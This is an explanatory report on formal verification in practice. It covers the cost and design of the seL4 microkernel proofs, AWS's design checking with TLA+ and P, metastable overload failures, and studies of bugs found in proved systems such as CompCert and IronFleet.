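Published figures for the effort range from 11 to 25 person-years. They differ mainly in what they include, as one can see from the breakdown that Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, provide:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Reusable tools and proof libraries | 9 |
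| Abstract specification, and setting up the Haskell translator | 0.5 |
| Proof that the executable specification refines the abstract one | 8 |
| Proof that the C code refines the executable specification | 3 |
| Integrity proof | 0.6 |
| Confidentiality proof, with changes to the kernel and specification | 3.4 |
| Checking the compiled binary | 2 |

The 11 person-years cover only the two refinement proofs. Adding the tools gives 20, and adding the specifications and the kernel gives 22.7. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* puts the total at about 25, including design and documentation. The line counts vary for similar reasons. The proof covers 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C, because the team left out the code that starts the machine. The usual figure of 200,000 lines of proof includes libraries and tool-generated proofs, while the two refinement proofs alone come to about 165,000.

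Klein and colleagues expect that proving a second, similar kernel would take much less work. They estimate 8 person-years in all, twice what a standard formula predicts for development without a proof. The factor of two is weak evidence, because both figures are estimates and the first comes from the people who developed the method.

In 2009 the seL4 team wrote that certifying software to a high level under the Common Criteria, an international security scheme, costs about $10,000 per line by the industry's rule of thumb. In a footnote to their 2014 paper, they corrected this to $1,000 and called the earlier figure an embarrassing typo. Their own cost was $362 per line, which is about a third of the corrected figure. The typo had made the difference look almost thirtyfold.

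People had found 16 defects in the C code before its proof began in earnest, and the proof found 144 more. These figures aren't a fair comparison of testing with proof, because the 16 were found while students were using the kernel in projects and colleagues were moving it to another type of processor. A determined testing campaign might have found many more. The total of 160 also excludes roughly 250 changes that fixed bugs in the design during the first proof.

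The 144 were mostly ordinary mistakes, such as typos, misreadings of the specification and places that somebody had forgotten to update. For example, the interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting, but in one place the code compared the result with NULL, which is zero. Many of these mistakes could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. None was a flaw in an algorithm, because the team had already removed those during the first proof. Klein and colleagues were surprised by how many typos the proof had found in the executable specification, which the team had tested fairly well. This is better evidence for proof than the ratio of 144 to 16, because here the testing was thorough enough for a fair comparison.

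### A kernel designed to be proved

The team designed seL4 as a new kernel so that the proof would be manageable, starting by limiting concurrency. When two activities can interleave, a proof has to consider what each might do between any two steps of the other. The verified seL4 therefore runs on a single processor core and keeps interrupts switched off while it works. At a few chosen points it checks whether an interrupt is waiting. If so, it leaves the current operation, handles the interrupt and restarts the operation from the beginning, including all its checks. Deleting an object can take a long time, so the kernel records its progress in the object or in the last remaining capability for it, and the next attempt continues from there.

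Most system calls have two phases. In the first, the kernel checks the arguments and the caller's authority without changing anything. In the second, it carries out the request and cannot fail. The team therefore never had to prove that the kernel could undo a half-finished operation.

seL4 moves almost all memory management out of the kernel. When the machine starts, the kernel keeps a fixed amount of memory for itself and gives the first user program capabilities for the rest. To create a thread, a program must supply the memory where the kernel will keep the thread's record. This prevents the kernel from running out of memory and stops one program from using up another's share through the kernel. The team had to prove only that the mechanism works, for instance that new objects fit inside their region and do not overlap. Programs outside the kernel are responsible for dividing memory sensibly,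 and verifying them is a separate, optional task.

The programmers also gave up parts of the C language, including goto statements, calls through function pointers, and taking the address of a local variable.

Message speed, which mostly determines a microkernel's performance, suffered very little. In 2009 a message took 224 processor cycles on seL4 and 206 on OKL4, a related kernel with hand-written assembly code, but seL4's fast route for messages had not yet been verified. When the team verified it, they found a few defects in rare cases. Fixing them required extra checks, which raised the time to 259 cycles. Later tuning reduced it to 227.

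Interrupt response suffered more. A device that raises an interrupt may have to wait for the kernel to finish its current work, and the first analysis showed that this wait could last about a second. After a redesign, Klein and colleagues could guarantee a maximum of 481 microseconds. They thought they could reach about 60 without the requirement of proof, because a faster response needs more points at which the kernel can stop, and each one adds invariants that are hard to prove.

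Such a small kernel is also hard to build on. Heiser (2026), in *IEEE Reliability Magazine*, calls seL4 "the assembly language of OSes" and reports that most successful deployments needed its creators or people they had trained. The Chinese carmaker NIO has nevertheless used it in production cars since 2024, and it runs in some national security systems. In an earlier test for the US defence research agency DARPA, professional hackers had full access to the camera software on an unmanned helicopter in flight but could not reach the flight controls from there.

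### Proving that the specification is secure

Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could dismiss their main theorem because it shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They responded by stating some of what users want from a kernel in a much simpler form and proving that the abstract specification provides it.

The team started with a policy that sorts everything in the system into groups and lists what each group may do to the others. Integrity means that when the kernel acts on behalf of a program, it changes nothing outside that program's group except where the policy permits. A companion theorem shows that a program cannot acquire more authority than the policy gives it. The two proofs together took only 7.4 person-months, because the team could work with the abstract specification and the refinement theorem extended the results to the C code. The team estimates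 that proving the same properties directly on the C code would have taken about ten times as long.

Confidentiality was harder to prove because a leak cannot be detected from a single run. A change in a program's memory does not by itself show what the program has learned. The proof therefore compares two runs. They start from machine states that are identical in everything the policy lets program P learn about, but differ in a password held by another program. After the kernel takes one step from each state, P must not be able to tell the results apart.

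Refinement does not automatically preserve this property. Klein and colleagues give the example of a specification that sets a variable v1, belonging to one program, to either 0 or 1. The following code is a correct refinement, because it always produces one of the two permitted values:

if (v2) v1 = 0; else v1 = 1;

But if v2 belongs to another program, the code reveals whether v2 is zero. An implementation could leak a secret through any choice that the specification leaves open. The team therefore had to write a second version of the abstract specification without any free choices that programs could observe, including the scheduler's. They kept the original because it is simpler to reason about when secrecy does not matter.

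The scheduler also had to change, because its choice of which group to run next could depend on what other groups were doing. The new version can switch between groups in a fixed rotation. Removing the free choices and repairing the proofs took 18.5 person-months, almost as much as the 20.4 needed to prove confidentiality itself. The result holds only for systems configured in a particular way, for example with device interrupts disabled, and it does not rule out timing leaks.

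### Checking the machine code

The 2009 theorem covered the kernel's C code, but processors run machine code, and compilers can introduce errors. The team first tried CompCert, a compiler that other researchers had proved correct, but the compiled kernel crashed. The team's instructions for the linker, the tool that combines the compiled pieces into one program, relied on how their usual compiler, GCC, behaved. The fault was easy to fix, but it showed that an unproved step between two proved ones can break the system.

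They then checked GCC's output instead of trusting the compiler. A tool works out what each function's machine code does, using a formal model of the Arm processor that other researchers had tested against real chips. Automatic solvers then try to prove that the machine code does only what the C function allows. By 2014 this worked for every function in the original proof, provided GCC used a moderate level of optimisation, which made most operations 15–25% slower than in the normal version. At the normal level, it worked for 214 of 266 functions. The check found no compiler bugs. According to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, it now also covers 64-bit RISC-V, an open processor design.

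### Keeping the proof up to date

De Millo and colleagues pointed out that a proof may no longer hold after the program changes, and the seL4 team has had to deal with this problem for more than fifteen years. An automated system rechecks the proofs after every change and identifies the parts that fail. Klein and colleagues found that the effort needed to repair them depends much more on how many invariants a change disturbs than on how many lines it alters.

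Small optimisations that took a day to write took two or three days to prove. A new system call that combined several existing ones also took a day to write and less than a week to prove. Adding interrupts and a full memory system took 1.5 to 2 person-years of proof, because it brought many new invariants that every operation had to preserve. A faster way of replying to messages affected less than 5% of the code, but it needed capabilities to appear and disappear in places where the old proofs had assumed they could not. Some of the properties that the team now needed turned out to be false, and the repair took about a person-year, 17% of the original proof effort.

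So most of the old proof still holds after most changes, which is more than De Millo and colleagues expected, but some small changes require a lot of new proof work. Developers therefore try out optimisations in an experimental version and move them into the main one only after talking to the verification team. In 2014 the fastest experimental version passed a message in 188 cycles, against 227 for the verified one, and the team was not sure that verifying the faster version would be worth the effort.

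Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, examined 15,018 lemmas, with about 215,000 lines of proof, from seL4 and two other large verification projects. They found that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves. The same group had already found that effort grows in proportion to the length of the proof, so doubling the length of a statement means about four times the work.

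Heiser applies this rule to whole systems. If verifying a system with a specification of size n takes n² units of effort, then dividing it into k separate modules reduces the effort to k × (n/k)², or n²/k, so ten modules would take a tenth as much effort as one block. Heiser calls this highly optimistic, because the modules' specifications would almost certainly add up to more than the original. Dividing the system also doesn't help much with seL4, because its parts depend heavily on one another. The argument extrapolates from single statements to whole systems, but it suggests why nobody should expect the same method to work on a kernel a thousand times bigger.

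The kernel has stayed at 10,000 to 12,000 lines while its proofs have grown. Proofs and specifications together came to 480,000 lines by 2014, and Heiser now puts the proofs at well over a million. Much of the growth comes from proving new properties and supporting new processors. The original proofs covered only 32-bit Arm chips, and a proof for one type of processor does not automatically hold for another.

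The largest addition so far is a version for mixed-criticality systems, in which vital and less vital programs share a processor. It strictly limits each program's processor time, so that a network driver, for example, gets at most 2 microseconds out of every 10. In March 2026 Heiser expected the verification of this version to take until 2027. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 proof, had proved this version's functional correctness on RISC-V by the end of July 2026 and will now adapt the proof to 64-bit Arm. Later in 2026 the company finished the confidentiality proof for the standard kernel on 64-bit Arm, which completed the security proofs for that processor type. A release from the same period fixed faults in code and configurations that the proofs do not cover.

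## Amazon Web Services: checking designs with TLA+ and later tools

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out storage and computing power. Its services run on large numbers of machines that exchange messages, and any machine can fail at any moment. By 2013 its storage service S3 was regularly handling 1.1 million requests per second. At that rate, an accident that affects one request in a billion happens about four times an hour.

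*Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) describes how AWS engineers began using the specification language TLA+ in 2011. They were worried about design errors, where the code does exactly what its designers intended but the design fails in some rare situation. They wrote a description of the design, usually a few hundred lines long, and had a tool search it for mistakes. They tested the code separately rather than proving, as the Line 14 and seL4 teams did, that it matched its specification.

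### A counter in TLA+

Leslie Lamport, who created TLA+, also designed Paxos, a widely used algorithm that lets machines agree on a value even if some fail. In TLA+, a state assigns a value to every variable, and a behavior is a sequence of states. A specification describes all the behaviors a system may have. It consists of an initial condition, which defines the possible first states, and a next-step relation, which defines the states that may follow each state. Engineers write the properties they want to check in the same language.

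In a simple example, two processes, A and B, run at the same time, and each must add one to a counter that starts at 0. Each process reads the counter, saves a copy of its value, and then writes that value plus one back to the counter. The specification needs variables for the counter, for each process's saved value, and for each process's position, which is "read", "write" or "done". The initial condition is that the counter is 0 and both positions are "read".

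The next-step relation lists the possible steps. TLA+ uses a prime to mark the value of a variable in the next state, so A's writing step looks roughly like this:

position_A = "write" and counter′ = remembered_A + 1 and position_A′ = "done" and all other variables stay the same

The last clause is a frame condition. Without it, the specification would allow B's remembered number to change to anything while A writes. The complete next-step relation is "A reads, or A writes, or B reads, or B writes". It does not specify whose turn it is, so the steps of A and B can come in any order.

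The property to check is that no update gets lost:

(position_A = "done" and position_B = "done") ⇒ counter = 2

The model checker for TLA+, called TLC, finds a violation here and returns a counterexample trace such as this one:

| Step | Counter | A remembers | B remembers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | | |
| A reads | 0 | 0 | |
| B reads | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A writes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B writes | 1 | 0 | 0 |

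Both processes have finished, but the counter is at 1 because B overwrote A's update. The four steps can happen in six orders. In two of them, one process finishes before the other starts, and the counter ends at 2. In the other four, both processes read before either writes, and an update gets lost.

One fix is to make reading and writing a single indivisible step, which many databases can do. Only two orders are then possible, and both end at 2. But if the specification treats the update as one step and the code performs it in two, TLC will report no error even though the code can lose updates. Newcombe and colleagues complain that ordinary design documents often omit which operations are indivisible.

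TLA+ can also express liveness. *What TLA+ can and can't check* (Wayne, 2026) explains the operators "always", which makes a claim about all future states, and "eventually", which makes a claim about at least one. The property "eventually both processes are done" fails for the counter specification as written, because nothing forces a process to take its next step. The engineer has to add the assumption that a process that can take a step eventually will, and then set TLC to check the liveness property as well.

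### Why tests miss such bugs

With n processes there are 2n steps, which could come in (2n)! orders if there were no restrictions. Each process must read before it writes, and this halves the number of orders once for each process. The number of interleavings is therefore

(2n)! / 2ⁿ

This gives 6 orderings for two processes, 90 for three, 2,520 for four and 113,400 for five. For ten processes there are about 2.4 quadrillion, and a tester who tried a million every second would need about 75 years to try them all.

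The counter ends at the right value only if the processes take their turns one after another, which can happen in n! ways. For ten processes, that is 3.6 million of the 2.4 quadrillion possible orders. But the orders are not equally likely. A process usually writes a tiny fraction of a second after it reads, so another process rarely gets in between. Tests therefore keep producing the few orders that work, and the others turn up when the system is busy. Newcombe and colleagues similarly note that people are poor at judging how often supposedly rare combinations of events occur at this scale.

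TLC does not have to follow every order separately. Whether A or B reads first, they reach the same state, where both processes have stored 0, and TLC continues from that state only once. The counter with two processes has just 13 reachable states, but the number grows very quickly as the model gets bigger, which limits how large an instance TLC can check.

The AWS engineers also include failures in the next-step relation. A disk error, crash, restart, lost message or operator action becomes one more step that can happen at any point. The engineers also write down their assumptions, for instance that a process keeps its state as long as it has not restarted. Surviving hardware failures and other faults of this kind is the main thing an AWS design has to do, whereas the proofs for Line 14 and seL4 did not cover hardware failures.

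### What the engineers had found by 2014

By 2014 seven teams had used TLA+ on ten systems. Newcombe and colleagues give details for six components. Some of the specifications are in PlusCal, which looks more like an ordinary programming language and which a tool translates into TLA+.

| System | Component | Lines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 (storage) | Network algorithm | 804 | 2 bugs, and more in proposed optimisations |
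| S3 | Background redistribution of data | 645 | 1 bug, and another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB (database) | Replication and group membership | 939 | 3 bugs, some needing traces of 35 steps |
| EBS (virtual disks) | Volume management | 102 | 3 bugs |
| Internal lock manager | Data structure that works without locks | 223 | More confidence, but missed a liveness bug |
| Internal lock manager | Replication and reconfiguration | 318 | 1 bug, and confirmed an aggressive optimisation |

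That is ten bugs, leaving aside the ones in proposed changes, from 3,031 lines of specification. The abstract specification of seL4 alone is longer.

Tim Rath, who designed the way DynamoDB copies data between data centers, had tested the code with simulated message losses and run it for long periods under heavy load. He had also found several bugs in early versions by writing detailed proofs in prose. Then he learned TLA+ and wrote a specification in a couple of weeks. TLC, running on ten eight-core machines, found no errors in a small, complicated part of the algorithm, but in the wider algorithm it found a sequence of failures and recoveries that could lose customers' data. The shortest trace showing the problem had 35 steps. Design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed it, and Rath was convinced that more of the same would have missed it too. In a comment on *Challenges in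 Designing at Scale*, a blog post by the senior AWS engineer Hamilton, Rath adds that the bugs were easy to understand and fix once he could see the trace.

Another engineer, Bogdan Munteanu, specified an S3 algorithm with a known bug, which several reviews had missed and which had come to light only after months of testing. He spent two weeks learning TLA+ and writing the specification, and TLC then found the bug in seconds. The team had designed and reviewed a fix, but when Munteanu added it to the specification, TLC found that the same problem could still occur by a different route. A stronger fix passed. The algorithm is probably the redistribution algorithm in the table, in which case one of the ten bugs was already known. The case may still be the best example of what the tool is good for, since experienced people had studied the bug closely and still got the fix wrong.

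Newcombe and colleagues argue that a 35-step bug is worth worrying about because AWS has seen many combinations of events at least as complicated. In *Industrial Use of TLA+*, Lamport relays a report from outside Amazon of a bug that was found with a model and later occurred in use. An engineer used a TLA+ model to find a bug in the search software Elasticsearch that no user had reported, and the developers fixed it in the next version. Someone still running the old version then reported a strange fault, which turned out to be exactly the one in the model.

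The evidence from AWS is limited because the people who reported these results had also introduced TLA+, and nobody gave the same designs to a second team with more time for reviews. The claim that they would not have found a bug otherwise is plausible, but it is a judgment. One result does resemble a repeated experiment, since Newcombe and another engineer separately specified the same algorithm in quite different styles and both found the same critical bug.

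Newcombe and colleagues report that engineers at every level learned TLA+ and got useful results in two to three weeks, some of them in their spare time. But these engineers had a difficult problem and had chosen to try TLA+. Drăgoi and Schwiderski-Grosche (2023), in *TLA+ at AWS*, counted more than 100 TLA+ models in Amazon's code repositories and described the typical user as an engineer who learns the language alone in less than a week, repairs a design and moves on. They suspected that this description reflected "survival bias", and later experience supports their suspicion.

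### What it meant for a design to pass

Engineers first stated the properties a design had to satisfy, such as that all committed data is present and correct at all times, and then described the design. The design was done when TLC had explored a model of it and found no state or behavior that broke those properties. In that respect the procedure comes close to checkable completion, and TLC's result is clear.

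TLC checks all behaviors of a design, but only for a limited number of machines, records and messages, which engineers choose. Newcombe and colleagues write that the DynamoDB model was large enough to give "very high confidence". That confidence is reasonable, since many design errors show up with a few machines, but the check doesn't prove the design correct for a system with thousands.

TLC also checks only the properties that somebody wrote down. The lock manager's data structure had a liveness bug that TLC did not find, because the engineers had checked only safety properties. TLC worked correctly, and the 223-line specification may have been accurate, but the bug could still have left a customer waiting for a lock.

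Newcombe and colleagues report that engineers new to TLA+ usually ask how anyone knows that the program implements the checked design. Their answer is "we don't", and they knew of no tool that could establish this for systems as large as theirs. They argue that the specification still helps, because a correct program is very unlikely to come from a broken design, and because a good invariant can go into the code as an assertion, a check that runs while the program does. *The internet discovers TLA+. Now what?* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2026) gives the same two warnings twelve years later, that TLA+ checks a model of the software and that its main model checker explores only finite instances.

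Engineers usually had further use for a specification after the design passed its checks. AWS keeps changing its services while they run, and engineers reused the specifications to find out whether a change was safe. After DynamoDB launched, Rath added data migration between data centers to the existing specification, and TLC found a bug in the first design. Some engineers valued the specification mainly as documentation. Brooker (2024), in *Fifteen Years of TLA+*, quotes an earlier paper by a team that had checked its protocols with TLC but thought precise documentation was perhaps the most useful thing about TLA+.

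### The P language and the logs of running systems

When AWS tried to spread TLA+ beyond the first teams, many engineers struggled with it. In *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, Brooker and Desai (2025) attribute this to TLA+ looking more like mathematics than programming. Since 2019, AWS has therefore been developing another language, P, in which an engineer describes a system as a set of state machines that send each other messages. The counter would be one machine, and A and B would be two more that send it requests to read and write. This style is familiar to most Amazon developers, who already build services from components that exchange messages. A checker then explores different orders of messages and failures.

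The S3 team used P to check a change to the index that records where objects are. Until 2020, a program that stored a new version of an object in S3 and immediately read it back could get the old version. The team had to change the index to guarantee the new one, and using P, they found several errors in the design before the change went live.

It is unclear how far P has replaced TLA+. In slides from 2024, Brooker listed Aurora, DynamoDB, Lambda and EBS among the services still using TLA+. Andrew (2025) posted *Will there be a lesson learned on AWS 2025 East-1 Outage* on the TLA+ forum after an AWS outage in October 2025 that involved DynamoDB. The post gave an outsider's impression that Amazon had largely moved to P, and added that Ankush Desai, who had championed P, had recently left the company. Brooker is in a much better position to know, but Brooker's slides do not compare how much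 each language is used.

P on its own leaves the same gap between design and code. AWS teams kept pointing out that they ship the implementation, not the design. In 2023 the P developers responded with PObserve, a tool that compares the two. According to its documentation (p-org's *PObserve*), it works on the logs that a service already writes. Engineers supply a parser that turns log entries into timestamped events. PObserve sorts the events from all machines by time, checks them against the P specifications, and reports any sequence the specifications do not allow. If the specification requires each write to raise the counter by exactly one, and the log shows A writing 1 and then B writing 1, PObserve reports a violation.

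This check covers the real program, which TLC does not examine. But it covers only the runs that happened and the events that somebody chose to log, and sorting by time assumes that the machines' clocks roughly agree. It also has no natural end, because no number of clean logs would show that the next one will be clean, although a year of them gives a team good reason for confidence.

AWS also uses specifications in ordinary testing. A tester who generates millions of random inputs needs to know the right answer for each, and a formal specification can supply it. Brooker and Desai think this may be the most important use of specifications at AWS. The developers of ShardStore, which stores data for S3, compared it with a specification throughout its development, using random operations and simulated hardware failures. Testing how a program handles failures is important because many serious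 outages start with poor error handling. Brooker and Desai cite a 2014 study of distributed systems in which 92% of catastrophic failures began when a program mishandled a non-fatal error.

### Where AWS paid for proof

AWS also proved properties of the code itself for a few components, mostly those where one mistake would let an attacker through.

Cedar is a language for rules about who may do what, such as which employees can open a document. The Cedar team wrote an implementation in Dafny and proved that it has certain security properties. Customers use a separate implementation in Rust, which is better suited to production. The proof doesn't cover the Rust program, so the team runs both programs on large numbers of inputs and compares the answers to check that they behave the same way.

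Firecracker runs customers' virtual machines and gives each one emulated hardware, such as a network card. A hostile customer could try to break out by sending this hardware malformed requests. Its engineers used Kani, a verification tool for Rust, to prove that key properties hold whatever the customer's machine does. Parno (2026) reports in *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* that Amazon now also uses Verus for critical code, including key components of the Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps virtual machines apart.

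Speed was the motive for the third proof that Brooker and Desai describe. Engineers found ways to make RSA, a standard encryption method, up to 94% faster on Amazon's own Graviton 2 processors. Such code is full of tricks that are hard to review. The team used the proof assistant HOL Light to prove that the fast version is correct, and could then use it without worrying that one of the tricks had introduced an error.

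Model checking has brought similar savings. When a transaction in the Aurora database involves several machines, they have to agree before it becomes final. Engineers modelled this protocol in P and TLA+ and found that they could cut it from 2 network round trips to 1.5 without giving up any safety property, so every such transaction now waits for one fewer message. Brooker and Desai say that such improvements are common in teams that adopt formal methods. Faster performance is easier to notice than the absence of a bug, which may explain why managers kept paying for the work.

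In 2026 AWS began to combine these methods with AI. The P project now offers PeasyAI, which drafts P models and specifications from design documents (p-org, *Formal Modeling and Analysis of Distributed Systems*). *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) announces a technique that uses AI with automated reasoning to find and fix rare bugs in open-source software.

*A Correctness Approach for Modern Systems Software* (Brooker, 2026) describes a small project of Brooker's own, a lock client, which lets programs on different machines take turns. Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, worked on it for about a day. Brooker spent perhaps three hours on it and did not read any of the implementation, but expects it to have fewer bugs for its size than anything else in a 30-year career. This is a forecast about new software by the person who made it. If nobody has read the code, confidence in it has to come entirely from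 the component's design and the checks on it.

Part of that design explicitly addresses an assumption about the environment, that a program will act soon after checking that it still holds the lock. A program holds the lock for a limited time, so if it pauses for too long after the check, another program may have taken over. The client therefore offers a second method, in which the database rejects a write from a program that has lost the lock. This works no matter how long the pause was or how wrong the clocks are.

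### Overload that sustains itself

*Formal Methods Only Solve Half My Problems* (Brooker, 2022) lists questions that engineers can't answer with TLA+ or P, about how long customers will wait, what the service will cost to run, and what happens under overload. AWS engineers tackle these with prototypes, simulations and formulas. Overload has been the most troublesome, because a system can fail badly without breaking any rule in its specification.

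*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of a server that can handle 10 requests per second and receives 9.5. A client that gets no answer within 9 seconds sends its request again, up to three times. In normal operation the queue is short, so clients rarely resend requests.

When requests then arrive at 20 per second for 200 seconds, the queue fills to about 100, so a new request waits around 10 seconds. Its client gives up after 9 seconds and sends a second copy, while the first stays in the queue. The server then spends its time answering clients that have stopped waiting, and the new copies keep the queue full. If every client sent its request just twice, 9.5 requests per second would become 19, almost double what the server can handle. In the simulation, the queue was still full 600 seconds after the extra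 load ended. New requests were back to 9.5 per second, which the server had handled easily before, but it was running at full capacity and almost none of its work was useful.

Engineers call this a metastable failure. Brooker and Desai count it among the most important causes of unavailability in cloud systems and note that "retry N times on timeout" is still common advice.

The usual properties don't catch the problem. Safety holds because the server never gives a wrong answer. Liveness also holds, but it is useless here because it sets no deadline. Alvaro and colleagues proved that a full queue in their mathematical model eventually empties with probability 1. But in a model of two connected servers, inspired by a real service, they calculated that the system would take about 10 million seconds, nearly four months, to settle into its normal long-run pattern.

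In 2014, Newcombe and colleagues considered specifying a deadline for answering every request, such as two seconds, but rejected the idea as unrealistic. The underlying disks, networks and operating systems do not guarantee their own response times, so no design built on them could satisfy the deadline. A deadline would also forbid brief slowdowns, which AWS does not regard as errors. The engineers wanted to rule out long, severe slowdowns, but they knew of no feasible way to model a real system so that a tool could predict them.

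Probabilistic models have brought progress since then. Alvaro and colleagues, several of whom work at AWS, describe a server with two numbers, the length of its queue and the number of requests waiting to be retried. They use the rates at which requests arrive, finish and time out to calculate whether these numbers will probably grow or shrink. Both tend to shrink while they are small, but past a certain point they tend to grow, and the server stays overloaded. They can also use the model to test fixes. For example, it shows the queue emptying quickly when operators admit only 8 requests per second, and the simulation confirms this.

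The model is an approximation, and its predictions diverged from the simulation until the researchers changed the timeout from 9 seconds to 10.54 and the arrival rate from 9.5 to 9.43. They still report that it helps engineers find and reproduce metastable failures within hours instead of weeks. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) recommends using such models together with simulators and imitation services, because testing every possible configuration on a real service is infeasible.

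Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* that the focus on overload is a mistake. In their version of the example, a server can handle 35 requests per step and receives 30, and clients retry after four steps. The system recovers from a short surge but collapses after a stronger one. They attribute the collapse to the order of events. Clients retry at a fixed interval however bad the congestion is, and the server treats a retry like any other request. If clients wait longer after each failed attempt, the system no longer collapses. Having the server handle first attempts before retries works even better, because then no client waits longer than necessary.

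They also describe an incident at a large gaming company in which the number of active servers kept rising and falling. Each part of the system made corrections that disrupted another part. They designed a new controller and proved that it recovers from every disturbance of a specified kind. Engineers can therefore now prove that at least some systems are safe from this type of failure, provided they can specify in advance which disturbances to expect.

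## Errors found in systems after they had been specified or proved

A system can pass its check and still fail for any of four reasons. The specification may require the wrong thing, or it may omit a property that users need. Some of the code may be unproved. An assumption about the environment may also be false, such as the assumption that the network delivers each message once. Since 2011 several groups have looked for errors in proved systems, and their findings give some idea of how often each of these happens.

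### Random programs and a proved compiler

CompCert is the C compiler that the seL4 team later tried. Xavier Leroy and colleagues used the proof assistant Rocq, then called Coq, to prove that the machine code it produces does only what the C program allows. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert alongside GCC, LLVM and several commercial compilers. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the output and compared the results. If one result differed from the rest, the compiler that produced it was probably at fault. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code for some valid program.

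CompCert, a formally verified C compiler, miscompiled a short function that checks whether −1 is at most the value of "1 && x". In C, "1 && x" is always 0 or 1, so the function should return 1. CompCert compared the values as unsigned numbers, which turned −1 into 4,294,967,295, and the compiled function returned 0. This bug and five like it were in the front end, which reads the C text and works out the type of each expression. The front end had no proof at the time, but Leroy later extended the proof to cover some of this work.

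Two more bugs came from a gap in CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor. An instruction that reserves memory has only 16 bits for the amount, but the description set no limit. CompCert could therefore generate an instruction to reserve 44,432 bytes, which doesn't fit. The developers had assumed that the assembler, which processes CompCert's output, would reject such a number. It did, so the mistake caused an error message rather than a wrong program.

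The researchers spent about six years of processor time looking for bugs in CompCert and found none in its proved optimisation passes, where the other compilers had many. This is better evidence than the reports that nobody had found a bug in the Line 14 software, because here we know who was looking, how, and for how long.

### Three proved distributed systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research systems whose builders had proved the code itself, not just the design as at AWS. The systems were IronFleet from Microsoft Research, Verdi from the University of Washington and Chapar from MIT. The researchers read and tested the code, concentrating on the assumptions behind the proofs, and found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients.

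| Where the bug was | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Unproved code connecting the proved part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| Specifications | 3 |
| Tools that carried out the verification | 2 |

Most of the eleven bugs in the connecting code arose from false assumptions about the environment. Chapar, for example, sent its messages by UDP, a network protocol that may lose a message or deliver it twice. The proof held only if neither happened, and a duplicated message could break the consistency that the proof was supposed to guarantee. This bug can be classed as either unproved code or a false assumption about the environment. The two categories overlap a great deal, because a program's proof depends on the correctness of whatever it leaves out.

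The three specification bugs are more worrying for anyone who wants to use a specification to decide when work is finished. IronFleet's replication library was meant to carry out each client request exactly once, and its code checked for repeated requests, but the specification did not require exactly-once execution. A programmer could have deleted the check and the proof would still have succeeded. Nobody had stated this requirement, just as nobody had stated the frame conditions and permutation clauses in the sorting example. One of the bugs in the tools could also let an incorrect program pass.

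The researchers found no errors in the distributed protocols themselves, which are the hardest part to get right and were the main focus of the proofs. They also built a toolkit to test the boundary between proved and unproved code, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. The count of 16 is not an error rate, because the systems were research prototypes and the researchers searched where they expected trouble.

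### What the seL4 proofs assume

The seL4 developers publish a list of such places. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out the following:

| Subject | What the proofs take for granted |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines on Arm, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel and for direct access to hardware, are correct |
| Hardware | The processor behaves as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it |
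| Caches and address translation | The kernel manages them correctly, and doing so has no effect on its own behavior |
| Boot code | About 1,200 lines load the kernel and put it into a correct first state |
| The kernel's own use of virtual memory | The team identified every condition needed for the kernel's memory accesses to work normally |
| Devices that write directly to memory | They are absent or well behaved |
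| Side channels (confidentiality proof only) | The model contains every route by which information can leak |

Some of these assumptions are much safer than others. The Foundation knows that the last one is false because the model leaves out timing. The confidentiality theorem therefore holds only for the channels in the model. For virtual memory, the team proved that the kernel satisfies a list of conditions the team wrote, but Isabelle cannot check whether that list is complete.

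A network card can copy incoming data straight into memory without involving the processor. If a faulty or hostile driver gives the card the wrong address, the card may overwrite the kernel, and no proof about the kernel's code will prevent it. Because the theorem relies on an assumption about devices, anyone who wants it to apply to a machine with such a card has to verify the driver as well.

On processors for which the team does not check the compiled kernel, the proofs also depend on the compiler being correct. Heiser (2026) points out that GCC is hundreds of thousands of lines long, and that its developers' interpretation of the C standard may differ from the interpretation used in the proofs. A release in July 2026 had to work around a bug in GCC 14.2, which on RISC-V miscompiled the call a program uses to give up its turn on the processor.

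The Foundation argues that a complete list of assumptions is a strength because people can then examine a few small pieces instead of many thousands of lines. It also advises anyone worried about the proof to worry about the assumptions first. The release notes from the last two years support that advice.

### Security fixes in seL4, 2024 to 2026

Developers can build seL4 for many processors and with many options, but the proofs cover only some of these configurations. When the developers fix a security defect, the release notes usually list the configurations it affected. The table draws on the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024), *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) and *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026). A virtual processor is the kernel's record of a processor that it simulates for a virtual machine.

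| Release | Defect | Verified configuration affected? | Where the error was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13, July 2024 | Crash when sending an interrupt to a virtual processor that has no thread (Arm, several cores) | No | Unproved code |
| 13 | Crash when discarding cached data for a page without write permission (64-bit Arm) | No | Unproved code |
| 13 | Memory that the kernel had cleared could still show its old contents (Arm) | Probably | Cache assumption |
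| 14, November 2025 | Crash through faulty records of virtual processors (x86) | No | Unproved code |
| 14 | A virtual machine's timer settings could revert to old values (64-bit Arm) | Not stated | Unclear |
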